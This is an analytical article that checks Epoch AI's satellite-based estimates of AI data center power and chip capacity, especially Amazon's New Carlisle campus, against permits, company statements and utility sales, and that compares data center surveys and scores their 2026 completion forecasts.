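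With no fans to count, an analyst has to multiply the number of finished buildings by a typical power per building. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses about 57 MW of IT power for each of the first 16 buildings and about 63 MW for each of the next ones. It draws on regulatory filings and cites an air permit filed in May 2026 for the power figure for Buildings 19 to 32.

The public generator numbers show roughly how that works. The Citizens Action Coalition's *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* reports that Amazon had asked for 414 more generators, which would bring the total to 909, with 2,400 MW. The coalition wants a moratorium on AI data centers, but Amazon itself gave ABC57's *Backup diesel generators at AWS Data Center Campuses in New Carlisle* a slightly higher count of 911. If the new generators are of average size and serve those 14 buildings:

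2,400 MW ÷ 909 = 2.64 MW per generator

414 × 2.64 MW ÷ 14 buildings = 78 MW per building

78 MW ÷ 1.2 = 65 MW of IT power

This nearly matches Epoch AI's 63 MW, which is expected if Epoch AI used the same permit. SiliconANGLE (2025) provides a better check. It reported that Amazon planned 30 buildings with more than 2.2 GW, which is 73 MW per building, or 61 MW of IT power if the 2.2 GW covers the whole site.

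Permits don't always match the equipment exactly. WVPE (2026) reports that Indiana's regulator found two generators rated at 1,600 kilowatts each where it had approved 1,500. The combined difference is 0.2 MW, too small to affect any estimate. In September, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management proposed a permit change to cover two new generators (*Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment*, 2026), which may explain why Amazon's count was two higher than the coalition's.

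The greater risk is that backup power covers only part of the load, as it apparently does at Fairwater. Overhead images would not show this, but a chip count can.

### Half a million chips in Indiana

Epoch AI lists Buildings 1 to 7 as operational from June 23, 2025, with 398 MW and 300,000 H100e. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told CNBC in October that Anthropic was already running about 500,000 chips in Indiana. SiliconANGLE reported "nearly 500,000" Trainium2 chips in seven buildings.

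Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, gives figures that make it possible to convert the chips. An Amazon engineer put a million of them at 1,300 exaflops (1.3 × 10²¹ operations a second) and roughly a gigawatt:

1.3 × 10²¹ ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip

1.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 0.657 H100e per chip

500,000 × 0.657 ≈ 328,000 H100e

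Albergotti doesn't specify the number format, but Ontiveros and colleagues give the chip's speed as 0.667 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, and 8-bit speed is normally twice that. Epoch AI's 300,000 H100e is therefore about 9% below the figure for half a million chips. It corresponds to 457,000 chips, which Amazon could fairly round to "nearly 500,000".

For power, the engineer's gigawatt works out to 1 kilowatt per chip, or 500 MW for half a million. If that includes cooling and other overhead, the IT power is about 417 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI's own figures imply 0.87 kilowatts of IT power per chip:

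500,000 × 0.87 kW = 435 MW

Epoch AI's estimate of 398 MW is 5% below the first result and 9% below the second. If the gigawatt was IT power alone, the estimate is 20% too low, which is still well within Epoch AI's usual margin. The generators at New Carlisle therefore seem to cover roughly the full load.

But Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, a few weeks after Garman spoke, so he wasn't confirming an earlier prediction. The entry calls his remark a "confirmation", but the staff already knew about it when they published. June 23 is the date Epoch AI assigned to the buildings, not the date of the estimate. The number of buildings wasn't a discovery either, since Weise and Metz had already described seven standing on the site in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*.

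Some evidence suggests that Epoch AI didn't simply work backwards from the 500,000 chips. A direct conversion would have given 328,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, which covers a Mississippi campus with the same kind of building, also uses 57 MW per building and cites no chip count. The comparison is a fair test of the power per building, although Epoch AI knew the chip count when it made its estimate.

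In a SemiAnalysis article published on September 3, 2025, before the statement, Ontiveros and colleagues expected just under a million Trainium2 chips at Amazon's largest campus, presumably New Carlisle. Epoch AI's figure for the first 16 buildings is equivalent to 1.04 million.

They also gave a reason to doubt the June start date, writing that three Amazon campuses "look built from the skies" but probably weren't earning meaningful revenue yet, partly because of trouble assembling the Trainium systems. The seven buildings were running by mid-October and may have started in June, but a picture of finished roofs couldn't have shown a shortage of working servers.

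### The million chips

On October 29, 2025, Amazon said Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. They can't all be attributed to New Carlisle, because Albergotti's source placed Project Rainier in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI's estimate for the five Mississippi buildings is equivalent to about 326,000 chips. If Anthropic was using all of those, which Epoch AI considers speculative, Garman's figure of 500,000 in Indiana would leave about 174,000 for Pennsylvania.

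SiliconANGLE reported the same day that the Indiana campus would pass a million chips by the end of the year. The reporters may have interpreted the same announcement differently, or Amazon may have had separate totals for the campus and the whole project. Epoch AI's timeline lists about 717,000 chips' worth of capacity at New Carlisle in late December.

### How much rests on the roof rule

Epoch AI counted 1,037 MW of IT power in service at New Carlisle by October 2026. Amazon's statement confirms that the chips behind the first 398 MW, or 38%, were running. Epoch AI judged that the rest was in service from roofs, generators and elapsed time.

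| Buildings | Listed as operational | IT power added | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | June 23, 2025 | 398 MW | Roofs complete for over five months; Amazon's statement in October |
| 8–11 | December 23, 2025 | 228 MW | Roofs complete for over seven months; generators and roof chimneys looked finished |
| 12–16 | March 23, 2026 | 284 MW | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar state |
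| 17–18 | October 19, 2026 | 127 MW | Five months after the roof, plus four for unfinished equipment |

The rule of thumb is that an Amazon building starts running five months after its roof is complete. This allows time to install power equipment and servers, which mostly happens out of sight. In practice, Epoch AI has used longer intervals: more than seven months for Building 11, about six for Building 16, and nine for Buildings 17 and 18. It also uses nine months for the next two buildings in the Mississippi entry.

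None of these intervals ends on a start date that Amazon has confirmed. Epoch AI assumed the first seven buildings were running after five months, then dated later buildings partly from its own earlier judgments. Garman's remark shows only that those seven took no more than about nine months, if their roofs were finished in January 2025. The rule also wouldn't be safe to apply to other companies. The cooling and generators at Fairwater's first building already looked complete in September 2025, almost seven months before Microsoft switched the building on.

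New Carlisle's first place in Epoch AI's November 6 ranking depended on a rule of thumb used to count the 127 MW from Buildings 17 and 18. In the last high-resolution picture, from June 3, 2026, both buildings had roofs, but their generators and cooling were still under construction. Without the two buildings, New Carlisle would have had 910 MW, and Colossus 2, then listed at 946 MW, would have ranked first.

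The computing estimate for Buildings 17 and 18 also depends on which chip they use. The entry's summary describes the campus as using Trainium2, but these two buildings add 1.04 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 0.75 for the older ones. Epoch AI's projection for Buildings 19 to 32, which assumes Trainium3, also works out to 1.04. If Amazon put Trainium2 in Buildings 17 and 18, the site's computing capacity would be about 780,000 H100e instead of 818,000.

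### What the utility sold

A campus this large should show up in the local utility's sales. At a peak PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle's listed capacity would mean 1,244 MW for the whole site, about a quarter of the record demand on Indiana Michigan Power's system. Indiana Michigan Power (2026) lists Amazon first among its largest customers but gives no figure for the campus.

Its parent company AEP does report sales by type of customer. Indiana Michigan Power's commercial sales were 1,414 GWh in the second quarter of 2025 and 2,341 GWh a year later:

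2,341 − 1,414 = 927 GWh

927 GWh ÷ 2,184 hours = 424 MW on average

AEP attributes its growth in demand mainly to data centers. Industrial sales in Indiana Michigan Power's area fell slightly, so most of the new load there is probably counted in commercial sales.

Epoch AI's timeline implies a larger increase. It has almost nothing running in the second quarter of 2025 and 910 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2026. At its usual 60 to 80% of capacity:

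910 MW × 1.2 × 60 to 80% = 655 to 874 MW

The actual rise was about half to two-thirds of that, and Amazon probably accounted for only part of it. Google is also among the utility's largest customers, and Utility Dive described Google and Microsoft projects in northern Indiana as early as 2024.

The previous quarter fits much better. Commercial sales in the first quarter of 2026 were up by an average of 421 MW on a year earlier, and Epoch AI's figure of 626 MW for most of that quarter implies 451 to 601 MW. Buildings 12 to 16 should have added another 200 MW or more from late March, but average commercial load rose by only 62 MW between the two quarters. Milder spring weather could offset part of an increase, since shops and offices need less heating, but probably not most of it.

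The 2025 figures may already include some of Amazon's load, if the first seven buildings were starting up before June 23. The chips may also draw less than Epoch AI assumes, so the capacity could be right and the average use closer to 40%. The simplest explanation for the flat spring figures is that Buildings 12 to 16 were still largely empty or idle, and that Epoch AI's March date for them was too early.

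## How much the databases and maps find

The campuses at Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle were easy to find because their owners or the press had already named them. Several groups are trying to survey the many data centers that get less attention. The completeness of these surveys is hard to judge because nobody has a full list to compare them with. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* notes that the US government has a monthly inventory of power plants going back to 2015 but nothing similar for data centers.

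### Epoch AI's growing coverage

Epoch AI's first list relied on what companies and journalists had written. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the staff searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to extract every cluster the articles mentioned, and looked up the details by hand. They also took entries from supercomputer rankings and chip rental marketplaces. The list grew to more than 500 entries, but the accompanying paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimates that the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

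Coverage depended heavily on how much each company had disclosed. The list covered 43% of Meta's computing capacity, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It included less than 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. It had fewer than 500 separate sites because a site was listed again if its cluster grew by more than 20%.

Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page now labels the old list deprecated and directs readers to the satellite-based database. That database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI estimated that these sites had 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide. It gave their share as about 15%, though those figures work out to 17%. The 13 large campuses therefore had about the same share as the entire older list.

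| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 (late November count) | 46% |

The July figures come from Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, and the September figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The increase between them is surprisingly steep. The database already had 75 sites by August 4, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and Epoch AI mostly prioritizes the largest sites, so later additions should tend to be smaller. The staff may have found some large sites late, raised their estimates for existing sites, or changed how they calculate the share, so it would be unwise to draw a trend line through these four numbers.

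Liang also gives the July sites about 12 million H100e, but that figure probably includes sites that were still under construction, while the 27% covers only chips in use. If 12 million were 27% of the total, the world would have had 44 million H100e in July, which is more than the estimate for December. The five largest sites in the current database have about 1.1 H100e per kilowatt of IT power. At that rate, all 99 sites would have about 17 million, and if that is 46% of the total, the world had about 37 million in December.

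### Where the 46% comes from

The share is a simple division:

Coverage = computing capacity at the sites in the database ÷ computing capacity of all AI chips in use

Both numbers are Epoch AI's own estimates. The top number is the sum of its site estimates, and the bottom number comes from its separate database of chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. That database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often don't disclose how many chips they sell, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

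Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It is easier to see how wide this is by comparing the capacity outside the database with the capacity inside it:

- At 79% coverage: 21 ÷ 79 = 0.27 times as much outside as inside
- At 46% coverage: 54 ÷ 46 = 1.17 times
- At 30% coverage: 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 times

The database may be missing only a few big campuses and some small sites, or it may be missing more than twice what it lists.

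Mistakes about individual sites probably add little to this uncertainty. The most doubtful recent additions, at Abilene, Prometheus and New Carlisle, total 538 MW, or 3.4% of the 15.7 GW in the database. Removing them would lower the coverage by less than two percentage points. Random errors at 99 sites should also partly cancel out. The wide interval must come mostly from the sales estimate, or from assumptions that affect many sites at once, such as which chips each company installed.

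The numerator and denominator also rely on some of the same data, because Epoch AI uses its chip ownership estimates to guess what is inside a building. If those estimates overcount one powerful chip, both numbers could be too high, and the share might still look reasonable.

Even a perfect search wouldn't bring the figure to 100%, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, where many of the older chips in its sales figures are presumably still running.

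### What the other surveys count

SynMax uses weekly satellite images to track 886 campuses totaling 372 GW. That is 18 times the total facility power of Epoch AI's 99 sites, but most of it must be planned capacity. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that just over 23 GW was under construction worldwide in September 2025.

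Plans can reach almost any size because they are easy to announce. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, most of them data centers, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). The record demand on the whole Texas grid is about 85 GW.

SemiAnalysis now tracks more than 6,000 facilities, including ordinary cloud data centers. Its sources include permits, property records, public records requests, and satellite images. Epoch AI's list is much shorter mainly because it covers only large AI sites, so the two totals don't show which group is better at finding data centers.

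Business Insider's reporters requested the air permits for data centers' backup generators from all 50 states and Washington, DC. They found 1,416 data centers that had been built or approved by the end of 2025. Their *See if there's a data center near you* (2026) maps these data centers and estimates each one's electricity use from its generators.

The companies' replies are a rare check on this kind of survey. Equinix, which rents out data center space, said it had 79 data centers built or under construction. The reporters had found permits for 56, which is 71% if all 79 are in the United States. Meta said it had 28. The map showed 38 because some of the permits were for offices with small servers. Those offices account for 0.2% of Meta's estimated electricity use, so a count of sites can be about a third too high without much effect on the power total.

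Estimating a data center's size from its backup generators works worst at the largest AI campuses. Some developers that build their own power plants install no backup generators, so xAI's Memphis complex and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana look far smaller than they are. Microsoft's Fairwater campus would also look too small, because its generators cover less than a third of its estimated load.

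Other groups count the power plants for data centers. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (Thomas, 2026) introduced a Cleanview tracker that lists the model, nameplate capacity and status of every generating unit at more than 100 gas plants. By October, developers had announced more than 100 GW of such capacity, up from about 90 GW in June. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 74 planned plants that would connect directly to data centers.

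Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants worldwide, has the highest total, with 189 GW of American gas plants in development mainly to serve data centers. That total also includes dedicated plants that aren't behind the meter, which may explain some of the gap with Cleanview. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports that 16.9 GW, or 9%, was under construction. More than half of the projects tied to data centers had no named maker for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start year.

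| Survey | What it counts | Total | Main evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Large AI data centers | 99 sites, 15.7 GW of IT power | Satellite pictures, permits, company statements | Free |
| SynMax | Data center campuses, including planned ones | 886 campuses, 372 GW | Weekly satellite pictures, some drone flights | Paid |
| SemiAnalysis | Cloud companies' own and rented facilities | More than 6,000 | Property records, permits, satellite pictures | Paid |
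| Thomas (Cleanview) | Gas plants for data centers | More than 100 plants, over 100 GW | Permits, company filings, satellite pictures | Paid |
| Business Insider | American data centers with air permits | 1,416 | Air permits | Public map |

Many public maps reuse somebody else's list. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026), a map made from a joint report with Earthjustice, takes its planned data centers from the FracTracker Alliance. It adds pipelines and the areas that have failed air quality standards, where permits are harder to get. The group identifies four gas projects just outside the Dallas-Fort Worth ozone area and links to Global Energy Monitor's wiki for three of them. The map helps show how developers choose locations, but it doesn't independently confirm that the plants exist.

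Globaia's *The Build-out* likewise takes every figure from Epoch AI. It marks each date on which someone looked at a site, so readers can see where the line between two dates is inferred. Epoch AI's own timelines would be easier to read with the same marks.

A map can also make it unclear what its source counted. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) uses Cleanview's data to show 13,200 MW operating in the United States and 250 planned data centers that would increase this more than sevenfold. The article says Cleanview counts individual buildings, but the planned ones would have to average over 300 MW each to add that much. Abilene's buildings have 103 MW of IT power each, so many of the 250 are probably whole campuses. The 13,200 MW also can't cover every American data center, since Epoch AI's mostly American list of AI sites alone totaled more than that by November.

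### Disagreements that come from definitions

In early 2026 Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis seemed to disagree about which AI data center was the largest. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reported that Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis put two groups of Google sites at the top, one around Omaha and Council Bluffs and the other around Columbus, Ohio.

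SemiAnalysis treats separate campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast networks let them train a model together. Epoch AI groups campuses by distance, and lists Omaha and Council Bluffs separately. SemiAnalysis' totals also included ordinary cloud computing. It estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than a gigawatt of capacity, with only about 500 MW for AI. Epoch AI's timeline lists New Carlisle at 626 MW of IT power at the end of 2025, so it would have been ahead of Columbus if only AI capacity were counted.

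Different measures of power added to the confusion. Data Center Richness described Epoch AI's gigawatt as IT power, but Epoch AI was then forecasting when sites would reach a gigawatt of total facility power. On Epoch AI's timeline, New Carlisle didn't reach a gigawatt of IT power until October 2026.

SemiAnalysis' grouping is better for judging how large a model Google could train, if the networks work as SemiAnalysis thinks, while Epoch AI's is better for judging the effect on one town or substation. A ranking of "the largest data centers" based on either grouping would be misleading unless it included the definition of a data center.

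A dispute about construction has a similar cause. The research firm Sightline Climate reported that nearly 6 GW of data center capacity came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that Sightline expected about 12 GW in the United States in 2026, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Based on this gap, some outlets claimed that developers were delaying or cancelling half of the year's capacity.

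Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. BloombergNEF's figures also suggest a higher number, since about three quarters of its 23 GW, or roughly 17 GW, was in the United States. But both comparisons may include buildings due after 2026, which Sightline's 5 GW apparently leaves out. SemiAnalysis' objection to the 12 GW is stronger. If that total includes projects without a customer or equipment, much of the "cancelled" capacity was never likely to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a competing forecast, but the Texas requests show that the problem is real.

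### What the surveys miss

**Small sites** could hold much of the missing capacity. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have about 100 MW of IT power when finished, though it sets a lower bar outside the United States. If the missing capacity uses power as efficiently as the rest, the 46% estimate leaves about 18 GW outside the database:

15.7 GW × 54 ÷ 46 = 18.4 GW

That would fill almost 370 sites of 50 MW each. Some may be in ordinary city buildings without the usual outdoor signs. Others may be large sites that nobody has noticed. Thomas gives the example of a gas plant at the developer Novva's campus in West Jordan, Utah, which recently began operating with almost no media coverage, although it is one of the largest of its kind in the country.

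**Countries with few public permits** are harder to cover. Liang reports only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest in July 2026. China's actual share of the world's large AI sites may have been higher than one in twenty, because a search that starts with news stories and permits works best where companies and local governments publish the most.

Even so, investigators can learn a lot about a Chinese site once they know where to look. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found satellite pictures of villages demolished to make way for data centers, and used Huawei's own documents to judge that a large part of the Horinger campus was for AI. They estimated that the campus had up to 286 MW of IT power for AI but only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. A database that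 selected sites only by computing capacity would therefore leave out many Chinese campuses with a large power supply.

**The user of the chips** is often unknown even when everything else about a site is clear. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies, and the contracts seldom reveal which buildings they cover. SemiAnalysis says its model breaks down both companies' megawatts by building and separates training from everyday use. Property records and satellite pictures wouldn't normally show this. The firm may get it from industry contacts, as it did with the name Prometheus, or infer it from chip shipments. Its customers have little way to check the breakdown.

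### Arguments about publishing

Epoch AI opened its database because outsiders had struggled to learn the true capacity and progress of the largest sites. Cleanview argues for transparency because the projects affect the grid, local economies and the environment, and people have to decide where to put them. The Federation of American Scientists adds that residents can use satellite images to check whether a company is following its permits, and that governments could use them to help verify a future agreement on AI.

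An incomplete database can still be valuable to residents if it includes their town. An agreement limiting a country's total computing capacity would be much harder to verify, because the country would put any chips it wanted to hide in the half that nobody has mapped. The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as only one part of verification, which seems right.

Companies have mostly complained about accuracy. Business Insider reports replies from four companies, and none objected on security grounds. Amazon called the method misleading because it gives a range, but ranges are normal for estimates. QTS made a stronger objection, that the map shows future electricity use, which is higher than what its data centers use now.

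FlowingData's *Map of data center infrastructure* (2026), a post about a US national laboratory's map of data centers, power lines and fibre routes, jokingly suggested keeping the map for when "we need to cut the cords in the right places". Such a map could help a saboteur, but the largest campuses are already visible in free satellite images.

Lockwood keeps a public list of large AI sites and leaves out rumours, partly because they are often wrong and partly so that nobody can accuse him of leaking private information. This makes the list easy to check but slow to change. It still shows xAI's first Memphis site as approved for 150 MW of power, half the grid supply that Thomas reports.

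The most serious objection is that publishing can make the evidence disappear. Epoch AI hid the names of Chinese clusters in its older list and rounded their figures to one significant digit to protect its public sources. It did so after reports that China had become less open because American think tanks were drawing attention to Chinese publications. The newer database names Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu. Huawei can't withdraw the satellite pictures, but the estimates also depend on company documents and local reports, which could still disappear.

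## Forecasts of completion dates, scored

When Epoch AI opened its database on November 4, 2025, it predicted that five American data centers would each pass a gigawatt (GW) of total facility power in 2026, and named a month for each. With the year almost over, three of the five have probably passed a gigawatt, all later than predicted. Meta's Prometheus has not yet reached a gigawatt, and Epoch AI no longer expects Microsoft's campus at Fayetteville, Georgia, to ever reach one.

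### Five sites and a gigawatt

Epoch AI's timelines now give IT power, so it must be multiplied by a peak PUE to get the total facility power needed to score the forecast. The table uses Epoch's default values of 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. It shows Prometheus at both values because Meta is a hyperscaler, but much of the cluster is in tents or other developers' buildings. Power increases in steps as groups of buildings start up, so the table shows the last step below a gigawatt and the first one above it.

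| Site | Forecast | Last step below 1 GW | First step above 1 GW | Month now implied | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 × 1.2 = 751 MW | 910 × 1.2 = 1,092 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 490 × 1.4 = 686 MW | 946 × 1.4 = 1,324 MW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | 636 × 1.2 = 763 MW | None projected | None | Never reaches 1 GW |
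| Prometheus, at 1.4 | May 2026 | 676 × 1.4 = 946 MW | 740 × 1.4 = 1,036 MW | January 2027 | 8 months |
| Prometheus, at 1.2 | May 2026 | 804 × 1.2 = 965 MW | 868 × 1.2 = 1,042 MW | July 2027 | 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 618 × 1.4 = 865 MW | 824 × 1.4 = 1,154 MW | November 2026 | 4 months |

**Abilene** is the best-documented miss. On September 10, two months after the forecast date, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, so the campus was still short of a gigawatt. The November date is only Epoch AI's extrapolation from an earlier building. A seventh building would be just enough to pass a gigawatt (7 × 103 × 1.4 = 1,009 MW), but Oracle hasn't announced one.

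At **Colossus 2**, SpaceX's filings narrow down the date without giving it. The draft of March 30 fits only the first two clusters, or 686 MW for the whole site, so the February forecast was wrong. The draft of May 7 implies about 700 MW of compute power at Colossus 2. If that means server power, as Epoch AI believes, the site had already passed the mark:

700 MW × 1.14 × 1.4 = 1,117 MW

The delay may therefore have been three months rather than four. Epoch AI's date for the step, June 15, is partly its own estimate.

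No company has confirmed the March date for **New Carlisle**. Epoch AI inferred it from how long Amazon's earlier buildings took. Using its own satellite analysis, Cleanview also found that the campus passed a gigawatt in March. But the local utility's sales barely rose that spring, which suggests the newest buildings were still mostly idle. The delay was therefore probably at least two months.

**Prometheus** has the longest delay, and only part of it comes from slow construction. Epoch AI's original forecast probably counted the five older Meta buildings that it removed in April 2026. At 1.39 kilowatts each, the 129,000 H100 chips it had assigned to them would have added 179 MW of IT power. With them, the site would have passed a gigawatt at the end of November at either peak PUE:

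(676 + 179) × 1.2 = 1,026 MW

By this estimate, the tents and gas plants account for about six months of the delay, and the misidentified buildings account for the rest. Epoch AI projected the dates still to come from the pace of construction at three buildings owned by the developer Vantage. But the pipeline company Williams has confirmed that its first gas plant there entered service only in late July, so the six tents beside it couldn't have run on its power in May.

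The forecast for **Fayetteville** missed in a different way. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 321 MW of IT power from October 14, 2025 and 636 MW from June 14, 2026, when Epoch estimates the third and fourth buildings started. Epoch projects no growth after that. With 636 MW of IT power, the site would need a peak PUE of 1.57 to reach a gigawatt, which isn't plausible for Microsoft.

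The forecast for Fayetteville was "borderline 1 GW", which is 1.31 times the present estimate. Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 four times out of five, so this is an ordinary error. It looks worse here because the forecast was about crossing a threshold. The site could still reach 1 GW if Microsoft is the tenant of two more buildings under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether it is.

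Microsoft's disclosures help check only the first stage. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives October 2025 as the start of operation, which fits Epoch AI's date for the first two buildings. The company didn't comment on the site's electricity use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025), so nobody can check the revised size against an official number.

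### A forecaster marking its own work

Company figures show that Epoch AI's forecasts for Abilene and Colossus 2 were too early, and Williams' account makes it almost certain that the Prometheus forecast was too. The length of every delay still depends at least partly on Epoch AI's own later estimates. This probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because Epoch AI has more often had to move its dates later than earlier.

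Epoch AI has since revised some of the dates in its chart of the largest sites, which uses figures from about June 2026. The chart listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e on May 28 and labelled that figure as part of the "observed frontier". Epoch AI's current entry for that date is 419,000. New Carlisle's next expansion has moved from June 21 to October 19. The date for Colossus 2 is now earlier, June 15 instead of July 1.

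The remaining wait from November 2025 was longer than Epoch AI had forecast then: about one and a half times as long at Abilene, twice as long at New Carlisle, and more than twice as long at Colossus 2 and Prometheus. Counting from the first land clearing, though, the total time at the three sites that have probably passed a gigawatt was only about 10 to 30% longer than Epoch AI expected. Both measures are fair, but the first matters more to a buyer waiting for capacity, while the second reflects better on Epoch AI's understanding of how long such projects take.

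The forecast was more accurate on other points. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 came first and second, as predicted. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and in late November ranked it first, with 1.475 million. Both figures are Epoch AI's own, but the forecast capacity was only 5% below the later estimate, while the forecast date for a gigawatt was off by three or four months.

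Epoch AI was also closer on Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. It forecast the first phase for March 2026 and now dates it to April 16, although Microsoft didn't call the building fully operational until June. The project's expected completion has slipped further, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028 in Epoch AI's November ranking.

### SynMax's test on 168 projects

Five sites are too few to say much about forecasting in general. SynMax has run a larger test of its own satellite forecasts, using the data centers that its partner, Industrial Information Resources (IIR), had listed on September 8, 2025 as due online by June 30, 2026. These 168 projects totaled 11 GW, but only 5.5 GW came online by then.

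SynMax forecasts completion dates from how far construction has come and how long past projects took to finish from the same stage. The fastest, average and slowest past projects give the earliest, median and latest dates. For example, if a site has only foundations in September and the fastest comparable project needed eight more months, SynMax's earliest date is in May. If the developer has promised to open in December, SynMax predicts that it will miss that date.

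The results come in three bands, according to how the reported date compared with SynMax's forecast:

| Reported date | Projects | Capacity | Projects that missed it | Share of capacity that missed it | Average slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 (92%) | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 (79%) | 79% | 106 days |
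| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 (66%) | 69% | 192 days |

The only project in the first band to open on time was a 30 MW facility. A buyer can mostly ignore a developer's completion date if it is earlier than the fastest comparable project could have met.

The bands overlap, since their capacities add up to 13 GW and the whole list has only 11. The third band evidently contains the other two, plus 49 more projects. Their reported dates may have been close to the median, because SynMax labels every band "within 90 days" without explaining the phrase. Subtracting the first two bands gives the record for those 49:

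(66 − 11 − 31) ÷ (100 − 12 − 39) = 24 ÷ 49 = 49%

This would explain why SynMax describes accuracy at the median date as near 50% although its table shows 66 to 69%. A well-judged median should produce a result near 50%, which also means that SynMax can't say much about a project whose promised date falls on the median.

Half of the listed capacity missed its date, so a person who bet against every project would have been right about half the time, measured by capacity. The 99% and 79% are clear improvements on that. SynMax's figures also allow a test in the other direction. Of the 5.5 GW that missed, 5.2 GW was in the widest band, which leaves 0.3 GW of misses among the other 3.5 GW:

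0.3 ÷ 3.5 = 9%

When SynMax thought a developer could comfortably meet its date, about 90% of the capacity arrived on time. This figure is rough because the inputs are rounded, but it may be the most useful number in the test for a buyer.

However, the test shows only that SynMax can tell which reported dates are too early, not that its own dates are accurate. For example, if a developer promised December 2025, SynMax's median was March 2026 and the site opened in 2028, the test would count SynMax's forecast as a success. A stricter test would measure how many projects finished before SynMax's earliest, median and latest dates.

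SynMax, which sells the product, also chose the list and judged the results. Only its customers can look up the individual projects. It had published the results by June 19, eleven days before the deadline, so a few of the projects it counted as late may still have met it.

The start dates aren't fully reliable either. They come from IIR, and vendors usually give them only to the nearest quarter. IIR's start date for the second Abilene building, for example, was too early.

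SynMax forecasts when construction will end, which it says is close to when operation starts. This is often true, but the northern tents at Prometheus were finished and still had no power.

SynMax counts 10 GW that came online nationally by June 2026, close to the 11 GW on the September list. But 5.3 GW of that 10 GW came from projects that weren't on the list. The developers' forecasts were good for the country as a whole but poor for most individual sites.

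Other estimates of delay are lower, partly because they count projects instead of gigawatts. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports Sightline Climate's finding that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Sightline expected 30 to 50% of large projects to be delayed in 2026. In April, SynMax itself forecast that about 40% of the year's AI data center sites would be more than three months late, which the companies denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

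### Why dates go wrong more than sizes

A developer settles most of a building's size before construction starts. At Abilene, the planned power per building stayed the same after the original schedule had failed. The opening date depends on whichever job finishes last. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that power, cooling, transformers, chips and permits each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and that their delays are unrelated. The chance that all five are ready is:

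0.8⁵ = 33%

If a data center needs five things before it is complete and four are early, the fifth can still make it late. Forecasts of completion dates are therefore mostly too early, while estimates of size are as likely to be too high as too low.

Many of these jobs leave little trace at the building site. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* advertises a method that uses only observation, without permit reviews or interviews. The forecasts therefore don't depend on what developers say, but an analyst who watches only the construction can miss a legal problem many miles away.

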